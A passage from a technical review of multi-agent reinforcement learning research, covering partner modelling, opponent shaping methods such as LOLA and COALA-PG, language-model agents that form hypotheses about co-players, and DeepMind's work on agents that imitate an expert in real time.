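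*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) addresses the problem in the training data by proposing two checks for a set of theory-of-mind stories. The first uses an advanced language model to look for simple rules that would give the right answers, and it finds about 80 percent of the simple shortcuts. The second measures statistically whether particular words go with particular answers. For example, if "basket" were the right answer in most stories that mention a marble, a model could learn to answer "basket" without following the story.

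The paper then compares ways of training language models on such stories. Reinforcement learning improved theory of mind in every setting, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of problem. The paper attributes this to the models learning to identify and track the key information in a story. That explanation is more plausible for stories that have passed both checks, but the method misses a fifth of the simple shortcuts and may miss a larger share of the complicated ones.

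## How acting agents come to model and influence their co-players

Unlike ToMnet, which only observes, an agent that plays alongside others has to choose a good response to the behavior it expects, and its response may change that behavior. Suppose a cook correctly predicts that its partner will be slow to serve the soup. The cook still has to decide whether to serve the soup itself, wait, or give the partner another job, and the partner will behave differently in each case.

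An agent may develop a model of its co-player because the model helps it earn reward, or its designers may build one in. Designers can also train an agent to account for how its actions change what a co-player learns. An agent that runs on a language model can write down guesses about a co-player's strategy and test them.

### Partner models that emerge from training

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether an agent would come to represent its partner's abilities without being trained to. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks in a small kitchen deliver as many soups as they can. Each partner had one speed for putting ingredients into a pot and another for serving the soup, and the slowest could act only about once every nine steps. The agent had no direct access to these speeds,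 but it had an extra action that set which of the two jobs its partner worked on.

The agent was an ordinary recurrent network. It trained for 15 million steps with many different partners and earned reward for delivering soup and, early in training, some extra reward for preparing it. Nothing in its design or rewards encouraged it to model its partners.

When paired with partners whose speeds it had not encountered in training, the agent made more soup than either a network without memory or a recurrent network that had trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at. Linear probes could recover a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, although they did no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent saw more of its partner.

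The researchers then trained another agent with the same variety of partners but no control over their jobs. Its memory contained much less information about their speeds, even less than that of the agent trained with one partner. Experience with varied partners was therefore not enough, and the agent's ability to use the information seems to have mattered more. When the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

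A probe can show that memory contains some information, but not that the agent uses it. The researchers did not alter the memory to see whether the agent would then assign different jobs. The probes may also have picked up traces of the agent's own orders, because an agent that has spent most of an episode sending its partner to serve soup probably has a partner that is good at serving. An agent that gives no orders has no such trace in its memory. The researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results don't show how reliably partner models emerge.

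In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with partners that sometimes changed during an episode. Halfway through a test episode, they swapped a partner that was fast with ingredients for one that was fast at serving. Soup production fell and then recovered in all three kitchens, and the agent reversed its orders.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that perceived only their own position, direction and whatever they were holding. The partners in this experiment differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, the blind agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues count this as partner modeling too, but soup deliveries are weaker evidence than probes, because a blind agent could do more of the cooking whenever soup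 fails to appear without estimating its partner's competence.

The agent that gives orders demonstrates influencing, one of the five ways of responding to a co-player, but its task is very easy because its partner always obeys. Its memory of the partner's speeds suggests that it also does some predicting. The experiment gives no evidence that it attributes goals or beliefs to its partner, because speed is neither.

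### OPRE and the opponent's hidden view

*Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents OPRE, an agent designed for games such as Running with Scissors, where a player can lose either by misjudging what its opponent is collecting or by choosing the right counter and carrying it out badly. An ordinary agent gets the same low reward in both cases. If it plays rock skillfully against paper, training may weaken its skill at playing rock, although its only mistake was to choose rock.

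OPRE separates the two mistakes by using information that is available only in training. Let $x$ be the agent's own history of observations and $x'$ what its opponent currently sees. During training, one network uses $x'$ to sort the situation into categories $z$, giving each a probability $q(z \mid x')$. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, then computes

$$V(x, x') = \sum_z q(z \mid x')\, c(x, z)$$

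where $c(x, z)$ is the reward to expect in a situation of category $z$. Since training rewards accurate estimates, the categories come to reflect differences between opponents that matter for reward. Each of the 16 categories also has its own policy $\eta(a \mid x, z)$, called an option, which serves as a response to that kind of situation.

The agent can't see $x'$ during play, so another network, $p$, guesses the category from $x$ alone. The agent's policy is

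$$\mu(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \eta(a \mid x, z)$$

and training pulls $p$ towards $q$ by reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_z q \log(q/p)$, a measure of how far apart they are.

Suppose the only categories are "rock" and "other", and the opponent is collecting rock, so $q$ gives "rock" a probability of 1. The agent has noticed some missing rocks, and $p$ gives "rock" a probability of 0.8. If the agent heads for paper with probability 0.9 under the "rock" option and 0.1 under the "other" option, its overall probability of heading for paper is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The divergence is $\log(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. Training reduces it by improving the guess, without changing how the agent collects paper.

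Vezhnevets and colleagues trained agents in self-play and tested them against unfamiliar bots that each stuck to one item. Two standard designs did barely better than chance, even though one had a critic that saw the opponent's view. OPRE did much better. In one episode, an OPRE agent crossed the map and looked at where the rocks had been. Its guess about the category changed sharply, and it went to collect paper.

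A standard agent that was also trained to predict what its opponent was holding still did much worse than OPRE. An accurate prediction evidently does not help much unless the agent also learns to choose its response based on it.

OPRE's guess can match $q$ only if the agent's own observations contain the necessary information. The method also made agents cautious. They won most of their encounters with the unfamiliar bots, but by small margins, because they had faced much stronger opponents in self-play. OPRE's early success did not carry over to the Melting Pot benchmarks, where it scored close to random in Running with Scissors.

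OPRE is an example of prediction. It trains on what the opponent sees, but its categories keep only what affects the agent's own reward, so they need not correspond to anything the opponent believes.

### ToMCAT's predictions and plans

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) connected a modified ToMnet to a planner. The ToMnet belongs to one player and uses only that player's observations. It predicts a teammate's next action and some features of the teammate's later behavior. It also predicts whether the teammate's reward function gives each of 13 game features a positive, negative or zero weight. For example, a "server" gets a reward for picking up a dish, while a "cook" gets a penalty.

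The planner is a diffusion model that gradually turns random noise into a plan, a sequence of future observations for both players over 64 steps. ToMnet's character and mental-state embeddings and the agent's own reward profile guide this process. Another network computes which action would take the agent from each planned observation to the next. The agent follows the plan until it runs out or reality differs too much from it, then makes a new one. This required about a third as many plans as replanning at every step and earned about the same reward.

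The researchers tested the system in an Overcooked kitchen with seven types of player, including one that only follows its teammate. The table shows the average team reward for 200-step episodes, in which each soup was worth 20. In the "known" condition, the agent had recordings of four past episodes with the same type of teammate. In the "unknown" condition, it had no recordings and used its observations from the first 100 steps instead.

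| Agent | Known teammate | Unknown teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without guidance | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Planner with the agent's own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Planner with the profile and ToMnet's embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 42.0 | 10.4 |

The reinforcement-learning agents in the "known" column had trained together, and those in the "unknown" column had not. ToMnet's embeddings clearly helped with known teammates. With unknown teammates, the full system did not significantly outperform the unguided planner, and it scored slightly lower than the planner given only the agent's own profile.

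ToMnet learned about unknown teammates during an episode. The average probability it gave to the correct profile rose to as much as 0.89, but this helped the team little. Sequeira and colleagues suspect that the training data were the cause. The planner had always trained with four past episodes available, and all its examples came from pairs that had learned to play together, so its training included few examples of how to act while a teammate is still unfamiliar.

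ToMCAT predicts what a teammate will do and, in a limited way, attributes mental states to the teammate by inferring what they find rewarding. The experiments did not test whether it can represent false beliefs. Although its plans cover both players, it may not be able to predict how a teammate would react if the agent did something else, because the planner learned which behaviors occurred together in recordings.

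### The gradient through an opponent's learning step

The co-players in these experiments had stopped learning before the tests. If a co-player is still learning, an agent can also influence what it learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a training rule based on this idea and the best-known early method of opponent shaping.

Take two players whose policies depend on one parameter each, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Their expected returns are $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A naive learner improves its own return as if the other player were standing still. If player 2 is naive, its next learning step is

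$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}$$

where $\eta$ is its learning rate. A LOLA player maximizes the return it will get after this step, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. For a small step, this is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \Delta\theta_2\, \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}$$

Player 2's step depends on $\theta_1$, because player 1's behavior affects what player 2 finds profitable. Substituting the step and differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ gives the direction in which LOLA changes player 1's policy:

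$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\, \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\, \frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\, \partial \theta_2}$$

For simplicity, the derivation treats $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ as a constant, which keeps the focus on shaping player 2's step. A naive learner would use only the first term. In the second term, $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ measures how much player 1 gains when player 2's policy changes, and the mixed derivative measures how player 1 can alter the direction of that change. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the rule has the same form.

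### A worked example in the prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one player defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round both players should defect, but in a repeated game each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did.

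Suppose player 2 cooperates in each round with probability $y$. Player 1 cooperates with probability $x$ if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Over many rounds, their average payoffs are

$$V_1 = -2 - xy + 2y, \qquad V_2 = -2 - y + 2xy$$

A naive player 1 looks only at $\partial V_1/\partial x = -y$, which is negative, so it returns cooperation less and less often. Once $x$ falls below 1/2, $\partial V_2/\partial y = 2x - 1$ becomes negative, so cooperating more lowers player 2's value. Both players end up defecting and getting −2.

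LOLA adds $\eta \times (2 - x) \times 2$ to player 1's gradient, where $\eta$ sets how large a step player 1 expects player 2 to take. With $x = 0.6$, $y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the naive gradient of −0.5 becomes $-0.5 + 1.4 = 0.9$, so player 1 learns to return cooperation more often. If $\eta$ is only 0.1, the total is −0.22 and player 1 still becomes less cooperative.

Foerster and colleagues gave each player five parameters, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and 81 percent of the time played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

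In one experiment, two naive learners got −1.99 each and two LOLA learners got −1.04 each. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the naive one got −1.54. A naive learner would therefore gain by switching to LOLA against either kind of opponent. The researchers also tried a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA learner it got −1.17, which was worse than the −1.04 that LOLA itself got.

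In the Coin Game, which has the same rewards as Melting Pot's Coins, naive learners took coins of either color. When LOLA agents had access to the exact parameters of the opponent's network, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own color. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behavior.

LOLA has another weakness, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behavior. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive and that it can shape this opponent without having to adapt to any shaping in return, so when both players use LOLA, both are wrong. LOLA can also push players away from stable outcomes where ordinary learning would leave them. *LOQA* (2024) describes two attempted repairs. SOS mixes LOLA with a more stable rule, and COLA tries to make each agent's assumption about the other match how the other really learns.

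A LOLA agent anticipates and influences its co-player's response, but its designers supplied the formula for that response. The influence also works between rounds of training. Once training ends, two LOLA agents that play tit-for-tat are only following a rule based on the last move.

### Learning to shape a learner

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, developed COALA-PG, a method that doesn't require the co-player's parameters or learning rule. It treats a series of games as one long episode. A naive co-player updates its policy after each game, while the learning-aware agent remembers all the games and maximizes its total reward over the series. It can therefore learn from experience how its behavior in one game affects the co-player's behavior in the next.

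Learners usually update their policies on a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. A single action has only a small effect on such an update, but the update then changes the co-player's behavior in all $B$ games. COALA-PG therefore gives an action in game $b$ the credit

$$\frac{1}{B} \left( R^{\,b}_{\text{current}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{\,b'}_{\text{later}} \right)$$

where the first term is the remaining reward in the current game and the sum adds up the rewards from later games across the batch. Suppose an action costs 1 now but raises later rewards by 0.5 in each of ten parallel series. The credit is $(-1 + 5)/10 = 0.4$, so training encourages the action. A method that followed only one series would see a loss of 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, whole groups of agents trained with methods that gave too much weight to the current game ended up defecting.

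Learning-aware agents extorted naive ones by making cooperation just rewarding enough that the naive player accepted an unfair share. In the worked example, if player 1 keeps $x$ at 0.6, player 2 does best by always cooperating, which gets it −1.8, slightly more than the −2 from always defecting. Player 1 gets −0.6, better than the −1 it would get if both always cooperated.

When Meulemans and colleagues let two extortionate agents train against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative. But agents that trained from the start only with other learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. Cooperation emerged reliably in groups that also contained naive learners, because playing with naive learners gave the agents a reason to stop defecting, while playing with one another gave them a reason to stop extorting.

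This also explains why LOLA leads to cooperation only in some cases. When a LOLA agent looks just a few learning steps ahead, the imagined opponent stays similar to the real one, which is also a shaper. Looking many steps ahead turns the imagined opponent into an ordinary naive learner, which the agent learns to extort, so two such agents try to extort each other and both do badly.

COALA-PG agents behaved similarly in a simplified two-player version of Clean Up. They got naive co-players to do more of the cleaning and to attack less often. The naive players still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

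### Shaping a co-player that adapts within an episode

The naive learners in these experiments changed only when training updated their weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* replaces them with agents that use their memory to adapt during an episode. Each episode was 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen responses to the previous round. The agents received no information about whom they were facing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

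The researchers traced how this happened by training agents in stages:

1. An agent that trained only with the simple opponents learned to identify each one and switch to the best reply within an episode.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more, first within episodes and then, as training continued, from the start.

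Cooperation disappeared when the agents trained only with one another, and also when the researchers told each agent which opponent it was facing. The paper's explanation for the second result is that an agent that knows its opponent doesn't need to learn how to adapt during play, so its co-player has no adaptation to shape.

The result held for two learning algorithms. One used a network to predict the rest of the game, including the co-player's moves, and simulated possible continuations before choosing an action. The other was A2C, a standard method that learns directly from reward. An agent can therefore learn to shape a co-player without explicitly predicting its moves.

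An agent that extorts an adaptive co-player relies on how that co-player responds to its moves, so the experiment shows the agent expecting a response as well as influencing its co-player. However, as with the feints in Running with Scissors, the agent may have learned only which sequences of moves lead to high reward. The game had two actions, and the simple opponents remembered only one round, so it is unclear how well the mechanism would work in more complex settings.

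Language-model agents can shape one another too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces the ShapeLLM method and tests it in repeated games against other language-model agents that are still learning. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the shaping agent steered its opponents towards outcomes that favored itself. In a Stag Hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, it guided them towards outcomes that benefited both.

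### Hypotheses in plain language

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built *Hypothetical Minds*, an agent that models its co-players in words. The agent receives a text description of what it can see and keeps a record of earlier encounters. A language model, usually GPT-4, uses this record to generate a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". The language model then uses the hypothesis to predict the player's next action, such as which items the player will bring to the next encounter in Running with Scissors.

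A correct prediction earns the hypothesis a reward $r$ of 1, and a wrong one earns −1. The program updates the hypothesis's value $V$ by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

and accepts the hypothesis once $V$ reaches 0.7. If a hypothesis starts at zero, four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, and the agent accepts it. One wrong prediction then lowers the value to 0.23, so the agent starts considering alternatives again. It keeps testing up to five of the best earlier hypotheses and shows them to the language model when asking for a new one, so that the model can refine them.

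The language model turns the best hypothesis into a plan and then into smaller goals, such as moving to a certain square. An ordinary path-finding program carries them out.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from four Melting Pot substrates, with five episodes per scenario. They compared it with three simpler language-model agents and two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and OPRE. Hypothetical Minds had the highest average reward in 20 scenarios:

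- all nine in the two-player version of Running with Scissors;
- six of eight in the eight-player version;
- all three in a cooking game;
- two of ten in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

It averaged 50.5 against a bot that always plays rock, while the next-best agent averaged 17.9 and OPRE 0.2. Its lead was much smaller against the bot that counters the player's last choice, at 23.2 to the runner-up's 21.1. In the two-player game, its rewards were close to zero or negative while it was gathering information, and consistently high after it accepted a hypothesis.

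OPRE did best in the other eight Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Cross and colleagues think this is because it collected items more efficiently, since GPT-4 often sent its agent across the map for items it could have found nearby. Inefficient movement can cancel out the benefit of modeling an opponent well. A player can also do well in many of these scenarios with a fixed strategy, without working out who it is facing.

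The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered in Running with Scissors. Separate prompts for forming a hypothesis and for planning worked better than one combined prompt, and testing the hypotheses improved the results further. Without this testing, GPT-4 guessed an opponent's strategy correctly only some of the time. Refinement helped most against the bot that counters the player's last choice. When the researchers kept the testing and refinement but removed the prompts about the opponent's mind, the agent did well against adaptive opponents but struggled against those that always played the same option. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 lowered the rewards considerably.

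The comparison with reinforcement learning is somewhat uneven. The prompts for Hypothetical Minds included the rules of each game, while the other methods had to learn them. GPT-4's training data also surely included descriptions of strategies such as tit-for-tat. The system was also expensive, at about $10 for 1,000 steps.

Hypothetical Minds predicts what its co-players will do, and its hypotheses can be inspected. These hypotheses can also attribute goals to a player, but the experiments did not test whether the agent could attribute false beliefs. The evidence that it influences other players is mixed. Against two Prisoner's Dilemma bots that begin by defecting, the agent defected until they changed to tit-for-tat, and then cooperated. It also earned a positive reward against the gullible bot, but not by feinting. Cross and colleagues report that the bot often failed to observe the agent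 and kept playing the same option, which the agent learned to counter.

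## How DeepMind's agents learned to imitate an expert in real time

An agent can also learn about the task itself from a co-player. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent at DeepMind to imitate an expert in a simulated 3D world. The agent follows the expert through a world it has never seen, and when the expert disappears, it repeats the route from memory. Its weights stay fixed while it does this, so all the learning happens within a single episode.

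### Earlier agents that followed experts

Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, put a learner and a teacher in a grid world of two to four rooms, with a goal in one of the corners. The teacher always knew where the goal was. The learner earned a reward for reaching the goal but none for following the teacher. When it could see only the area around it, it learned to find the teacher, stay close and follow it to the goal. It could do the same in a nine-room world without further training. If the researchers removed the teacher, the learner waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear.

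The researchers fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training, until the learner could manage alone. But by then the learner had presumably stored the layout of these particular rooms in its weights, and it had not learned to repeat a route after watching it once.

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) used a harder task called GoalCycle, in which an agent on a 13-by-13 grid has to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct tile and a penalty of 1.5 for a wrong one. Even with experts in view, ordinary reinforcement-learning agents all failed because they learned to stop after the first tile, which always earns a reward.

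Part of the reason is the way reinforcement learning uses experience. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward the agent collects after step $t$. Suppose an agent watches an expert unlock a door but earns nothing itself in that episode. Every $R_t$ is zero, so the whole sum is zero, and the demonstration has no effect on the policy.

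Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict its next observation. Since the agent's observations include the experts, the network has to learn something about how they move, even when the agent earns no reward. A few training runs still failed completely, but in most, the agent scored higher than the experts. The experts had to find the order by trial and error, while the agents waited until the experts had incurred the penalties and then followed them.

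The agents could also follow new experts in mazes and in a four-tile version of the task. However, agents that had always trained with experts stopped exploring when alone. Ndousse and colleagues solved this by having agents train alone in three quarters of their later episodes. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, neither of these earlier methods produced an agent that could recall a demonstration later in the same episode.

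### The GoalCycle3D task

Bhoopchand and colleagues turned GoalCycle into a 3D world, GoalCycle3D, with bumpy ground, obstacles to walk around or jump over, and large colored spheres. A player has to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, and the order and positions change with every episode. The player earns 1 point for entering the first sphere, whichever it is, and 1 for each correct sphere after that. It loses 1 point for entering a wrong sphere and gets nothing for going straight back to the previous one. After a mistake, the player continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first.

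With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ cyclic orders. Both directions around the correct cycle earn the same reward, so the chance of guessing a rewarded order is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

This probability is 1/3 with four spheres and 1/12 with five. In the four-sphere game, two of the other three spheres are neighbors of the first one in the cycle, so a random first move is right with probability 2/3. That move fixes the direction, so only one of the two remaining spheres can come next, and a random second move is right with probability 1/2. Only one sphere is then left, so the overall probability is $2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$.

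A player scores much lower when it uses only part of the cycle. In a four-sphere game tested in the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023), an expert averaged 20.4 when it went around all four spheres and 8.6 when it went around only three.

The agent perceives the world through a simulated laser scanner that sends out a 14-by-14 grid of rays in all directions. Each ray measures the distance to the first object it hits and identifies its type, such as terrain, a sphere or another player. For spheres, it also gives the color. Obstacles block the rays, so the agent can lose sight of the expert. The agent receives its own latest reward, but never the expert's actions or observations, so it has to work out its own movements from what it sees the expert do.

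During training, the expert was a scripted bot that knew the correct order. It was slightly inefficient because it went through the center of every sphere, when touching the edge would have been enough. For the main held-out tests, called probe tasks, the researchers recorded one team member, who also knew the order, playing each task alone. They then replayed these recordings as the expert, so the expert could not react to the agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of one person don't show how well the agent would learn from people in general.

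### Why reward can teach imitation

The agent earns reward only for entering spheres. Imitating the expert increases that reward because the expert's route shows the hidden order. Suppose a player in a five-sphere game has just moved correctly from its first sphere to its second. Only one of the three unvisited spheres comes next, so choosing among them at random earns $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$ on average, while following the expert earns 1. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach the agent to imitate without rewarding imitation itself.

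The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* argues that this cannot happen in a fully observed tabular world where the expert has no effect on the agent's reward. In such a world, the agent can see everything that determines its reward, which here would include the correct order of the spheres. A tabular agent learns a separate value for each action in each state. With the order visible, the best next sphere and the values of the agent's actions are the same wherever the expert is, so nothing in the reward favors paying attention to the expert.

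GoalCycle3D differs in both respects. The order is hidden, so the agent can get useful information from the expert. The agent also uses a neural network, which treats similar situations alike, so what it learns about following an expert in one world can help it in another.

Borsa and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their learner did better with a teacher when they hid the goal from it, but when it could see the whole map and the goal, the teacher made no difference to its final performance. An incentive to imitate doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to, however. Ndousse and colleagues' ordinary agents would also have earned more reward by following experts, but they never learned to do so.

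### The cultural transmission metric

An agent may score well next to an expert because it imitates the expert or because it can do the task anyway. To separate these, Bhoopchand and colleagues measure the agent's score under three conditions and combine them:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's score with the expert present for the whole episode, $A_{\text{solo}}$ is its score without the expert, and $A_{\text{half}}$ is its score when the expert disappears halfway through. The table shows four made-up agents and an expert that scores 20.

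| Agent | Full | Solo | Half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly and forgets | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows imperfectly and remembers | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Follows perfectly and remembers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Does not need the expert | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The first agent's value is $(20 + 10)/40 = 0.75$. The second agent's is also $(15 + 15)/40 = 0.75$, although only the second agent has retained anything from the demonstration. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, that the metric is poor at separating perfect following from a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. Telling them apart requires comparing the full and half scores directly. When the expert leaves early, the first agent's score drops by half, while the second agent's stays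 the same.

If the agent earns nothing alone and doesn't outscore the expert, a value well above 0.75 indicates some memory. An agent that only follows loses about half its score when the expert leaves halfway, so its value can't exceed 0.75.

A value near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent ignores the expert or that it has nothing left to learn. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* applied the metric in another simulated world and reported −0.056 and −0.010 for two versions of its agent, both within the margin of error of zero. The expert averaged 15.8 achievements per episode. The agents averaged between 14.4 and 15.4 when they could see the expert for all or half of the episode, and they did about as well without it. Because they had so little left to gain, the result is weak evidence about whether they could imitate.

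### The training recipe

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their recipe MEDAL-ADR, after its ingredients: memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomization.

The agent's memory is a recurrent network with 512 units, and the expert is the scripted bot. At every step, expert dropout switches the bot between visible and hidden with probability $p$. If $p$ is 20/1800, a switch occurs every 90 steps on average, or about 20 times in an 1,800-step episode. While the bot is hidden, the agent can keep earning reward by remembering where the bot went, so training favors memory as well as following.

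The attention loss trains the network to predict the expert's current position relative to the agent. It is the sum of the absolute errors in the three coordinates, weighted ten times as heavily as the reinforcement-learning loss. The true position comes from a sensor that the network never receives as input, so the agent doesn't need the sensor after training. The loss is switched off whenever the agent is alone.

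The agent learns from its individual reward, which includes nothing for copying, and from an attention loss, which depends on information about the expert that the agent itself cannot access. Bhoopchand and colleagues nevertheless say that cultural transmission can be learned purely from individual reward, given the right biases and knowledgeable co-players.

The loss also requires only that the network track the expert's current position, which is less demanding than predicting the next observation, as Ndousse and colleagues' network had to do. The DeepMind team tried past and future positions too, but *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the current position worked best.

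The last ingredient, automatic domain randomization, gradually makes the training tasks harder and more varied. It controls seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often the bot disappears. Each setting has a range from which the program draws values at random. World size, for instance, starts at 20 meters, and the program adjusts its upper limit as follows:

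1. It sets some training worlds to the current maximum size.
2. It measures cultural transmission in those worlds by running episodes with the expert always present, never present and present for the first half.
3. If the average is above 0.85, it raises the maximum by one meter. If the average is below 0.75, it lowers the maximum by one meter.

The other settings work the same way. This keeps the tasks hard enough for the expert to be useful but easy enough for the agent to learn from it. Training the best agent took more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, or at least 1.2 billion steps. The agent spent roughly the first 100 hours in small, simple worlds before the ranges began to widen.

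### What happened without each ingredient

The researchers then removed components one at a time and trained each reduced version ten times. They tested memory, the expert, dropout and the attention loss in simple five-sphere worlds without automatic domain randomization, and tested the randomization in complex worlds.

| Change to the recipe | Result |
|---|---|
| No expert | Score of zero |
| No memory | Score of zero |
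| No attention loss | Score of zero |
| Expert always visible in training | Follows, but cannot recall |
| Random difficulty, with no adaptation | Much less cultural transmission in complex worlds |
| Greatest difficulty from the start | Hardly learns |

Dropout and the attention loss serve no purpose without an expert, so the agent in the first row is ordinary reinforcement learning with a memory. It learned to avoid the spheres altogether, even though the first one always earns a reward of 1. The agent without an attention loss had the same demonstrations as the full version but ignored the expert.

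The version with the expert always visible is close to Ndousse and colleagues' method. Its agents learned faster at first because they could always follow the expert, but they came to depend on the expert's presence. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that agents trained with random difficulty and no adaptation reached only about half the cultural transmission of agents trained with the full method.

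Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the ingredients as a "minimal sufficient" starter kit. Their experiments support this for GoalCycle3D and the learning algorithm they used, but not for imitation in general. Borsa and colleagues' learner followed its teacher without an attention loss, though in a much simpler world. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that a stronger learning algorithm might not need that loss either. They also point out that imitation can emerge without automatic domain randomization, which maintains imitation as the tasks become more complex.

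### Four phases of training

The order in which the agent acquires its skills is easiest to see in a simple setting. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent on four-sphere games in an empty 20-by-20-meter world, without automatic domain randomization. Training went through four phases:

1. The agent explored and learned to move around, and its score hardly improved.
2. It learned to follow the bot. The cultural transmission metric rose to 0.75, the value for following without remembering.
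3. It began to remember the order while the bot was hidden, and the metric approached 1.
4. It learned to find the order by itself. The metric fell back towards zero while the score continued to rise.

In the last phase, the agent tried different spheres, worked out the order from its rewards, and then repeated the cycle more efficiently than the expert bot, which still went through the center of each sphere. The metric fell because the agent no longer needed the expert, not because it had lost an ability.

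A player loses little by experimenting in a four-sphere game because one mistake is enough to identify the cycle. If moving from red to green is wrong, those two spheres must be opposite each other, with the other two in between. If the first move is right and the second is wrong, the remaining sphere must come next. A player that reasons this way never incurs more than one penalty while searching. With five spheres there are twelve possible cycles, ignoring direction, and a wrong first move rules out only six of them.

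An agent that trained without an expert never learned to experiment, although the same reward was available to it. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that imitation helped the agent trained with an expert bot learn to do so. Following the bot gave that agent experience of completing cycles, which further reinforcement learning could build on.

For most of their work, however, the researchers wanted to avoid the fourth phase, because an agent that can find the order by itself has little reason to learn from others. They prevented it with automatic domain randomization, which steadily enlarged the world during training. Once the agent had learned to imitate, the metric then stayed above 0.7, even in worlds of 37 by 37 meters.

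### Recall after the expert leaves

To measure how long the agent remembers a demonstration, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran episodes of ten 900-step trials. The expert was present only in the first trial, and the world and the order stayed the same in all ten. The full agent kept scoring well for several trials after the expert left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. The version that had trained with the expert always visible failed as soon as the expert left. Both results held whether the expert was a scripted bot or a recorded human.

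The researchers tested whether the agent learned the order from the expert or used the expert only as a signal to begin and worked out the order itself. They used the two-action task, a method from studies of animal imitation in which a demonstrator shows one of two equally good solutions, in this case the two directions around the cycle. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. An agent that had found the order independently would have no reason to prefer that direction, so this is strong evidence that the information came from the expert. The agent repeats the expert's route even when that route is wrong.

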